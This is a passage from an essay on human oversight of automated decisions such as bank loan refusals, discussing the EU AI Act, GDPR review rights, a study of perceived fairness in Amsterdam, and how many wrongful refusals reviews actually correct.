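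Green's objection seems stronger against routine supervision than against a review that an affected person has requested. An officer who monitors 200 decisions has to find the errors herself, whereas a reviewer under Article 22(3) hears from the affected person, who knows her own circumstances and may have a bank statement to prove her case. The reviewer can still be biased towards the model, but she has information the model lacked, which is the main condition for a useful override.

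Green himself proposes that the law demand proof that oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide empirical evidence for its planned form of human oversight. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

A bank could get such evidence from a trial in which it plants errors in files and measures the officers' hit rate, their false-alarm rate, and the share of errors they are able to correct. It would have to repeat the trial from time to time, preferably without telling officers which files were part of it, because people may be more alert in a test than in routine work.

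Article 14 leaves room for such a requirement because it requires that people can oversee a system *effectively*, but it sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't prescribe a test with users. Calero Valdez and colleagues similarly complained that the Act required information on a system's accuracy and limitations but did not specify how detailed it must be or which methods developers could use. They feared that without sound methods of assessment, companies would comply hastily and inconsistently. Most infringements carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so companies have good reason to want clarity.

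### Feeling fairly treated, and having an error corrected

Yurrita and colleagues studied how the people oversight is supposed to protect view it. Their example was a system the city of Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers. Most judged a decision-maker's ability by whether a human was involved, and eight thought civil servants could correct the AI's errors. One said "There has to be someone checking" because databases can be out of date.

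The researchers then showed 223 online participants one of eight versions of a fictional case. In half, an AI system decided by itself whether to send the owner a warning letter, and in the other half, it flagged the property and a civil servant decided. The versions also differed in whether the system calculated a probability or applied rules, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

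People rated the combination of human and AI as more able and more benevolent than the AI alone. An exploratory analysis found that they also rated it higher on integrity. But benevolence ratings were below the midpoint in both cases, at −0.49 with a civil servant and −1.68 without, on a scale from −3 to 3. This may be because people expect little kindness from an office that sends warning letters. The type of model and the source of the data had no significant effect on perceived integrity on their own.

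Participants who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity more highly also considered the process fairer. Yurrita and colleagues interpret this as why human involvement improves perceived fairness. That is plausible, but participants answered all these questions in one sitting, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Someone who likes the process may rate everything about it highly.

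Some earlier studies found no difference in perceived fairness between automated decisions and decisions with human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this is because the person in those studies mostly supervised the AI's decisions. In their own study, the AI only flagged cases and a civil servant decided. If they are right, a bank might gain little goodwill by adding a supervisor to an automated process, and more by letting officers decide.

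These results don't show that the civil servant would have corrected any errors. The researchers used hypothetical cases and measured what people thought of the process, so a polite reviewer who always agreed with the AI might have scored just as well.

Applicants can see a review process as fair even if it corrects few mistakes. Suppose two banks each review 100 refused loans, of which 30 were mistakes. At the first, a friendly officer phones every applicant and listens carefully, but reverses only 3 of the 30 mistakes. The second sends short letters and reverses 24. Applicants might well consider the first bank fairer, especially as most will never find out whether their own refusal was a mistake. Being listened to has some value in itself, but the first bank still wrongly denied loans to 27 people.

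Even the second bank's figure covers only people who asked for a review:

share of wrongful refusals corrected = share of wrongly refused people who ask × share of their requests that succeed

If 10% of wrongly refused applicants ask for a review and 80% of those succeed, the bank corrects 8% of its wrongful refusals. If 30% ask, a worse reviewer who corrects only 40% of their cases would raise that to 12%. A bank could probably get more requests by putting the main reason and a what-if answer in every refusal letter, instead of waiting for applicants to discover that they have a right to ask. American lenders already include reasons in their letters.
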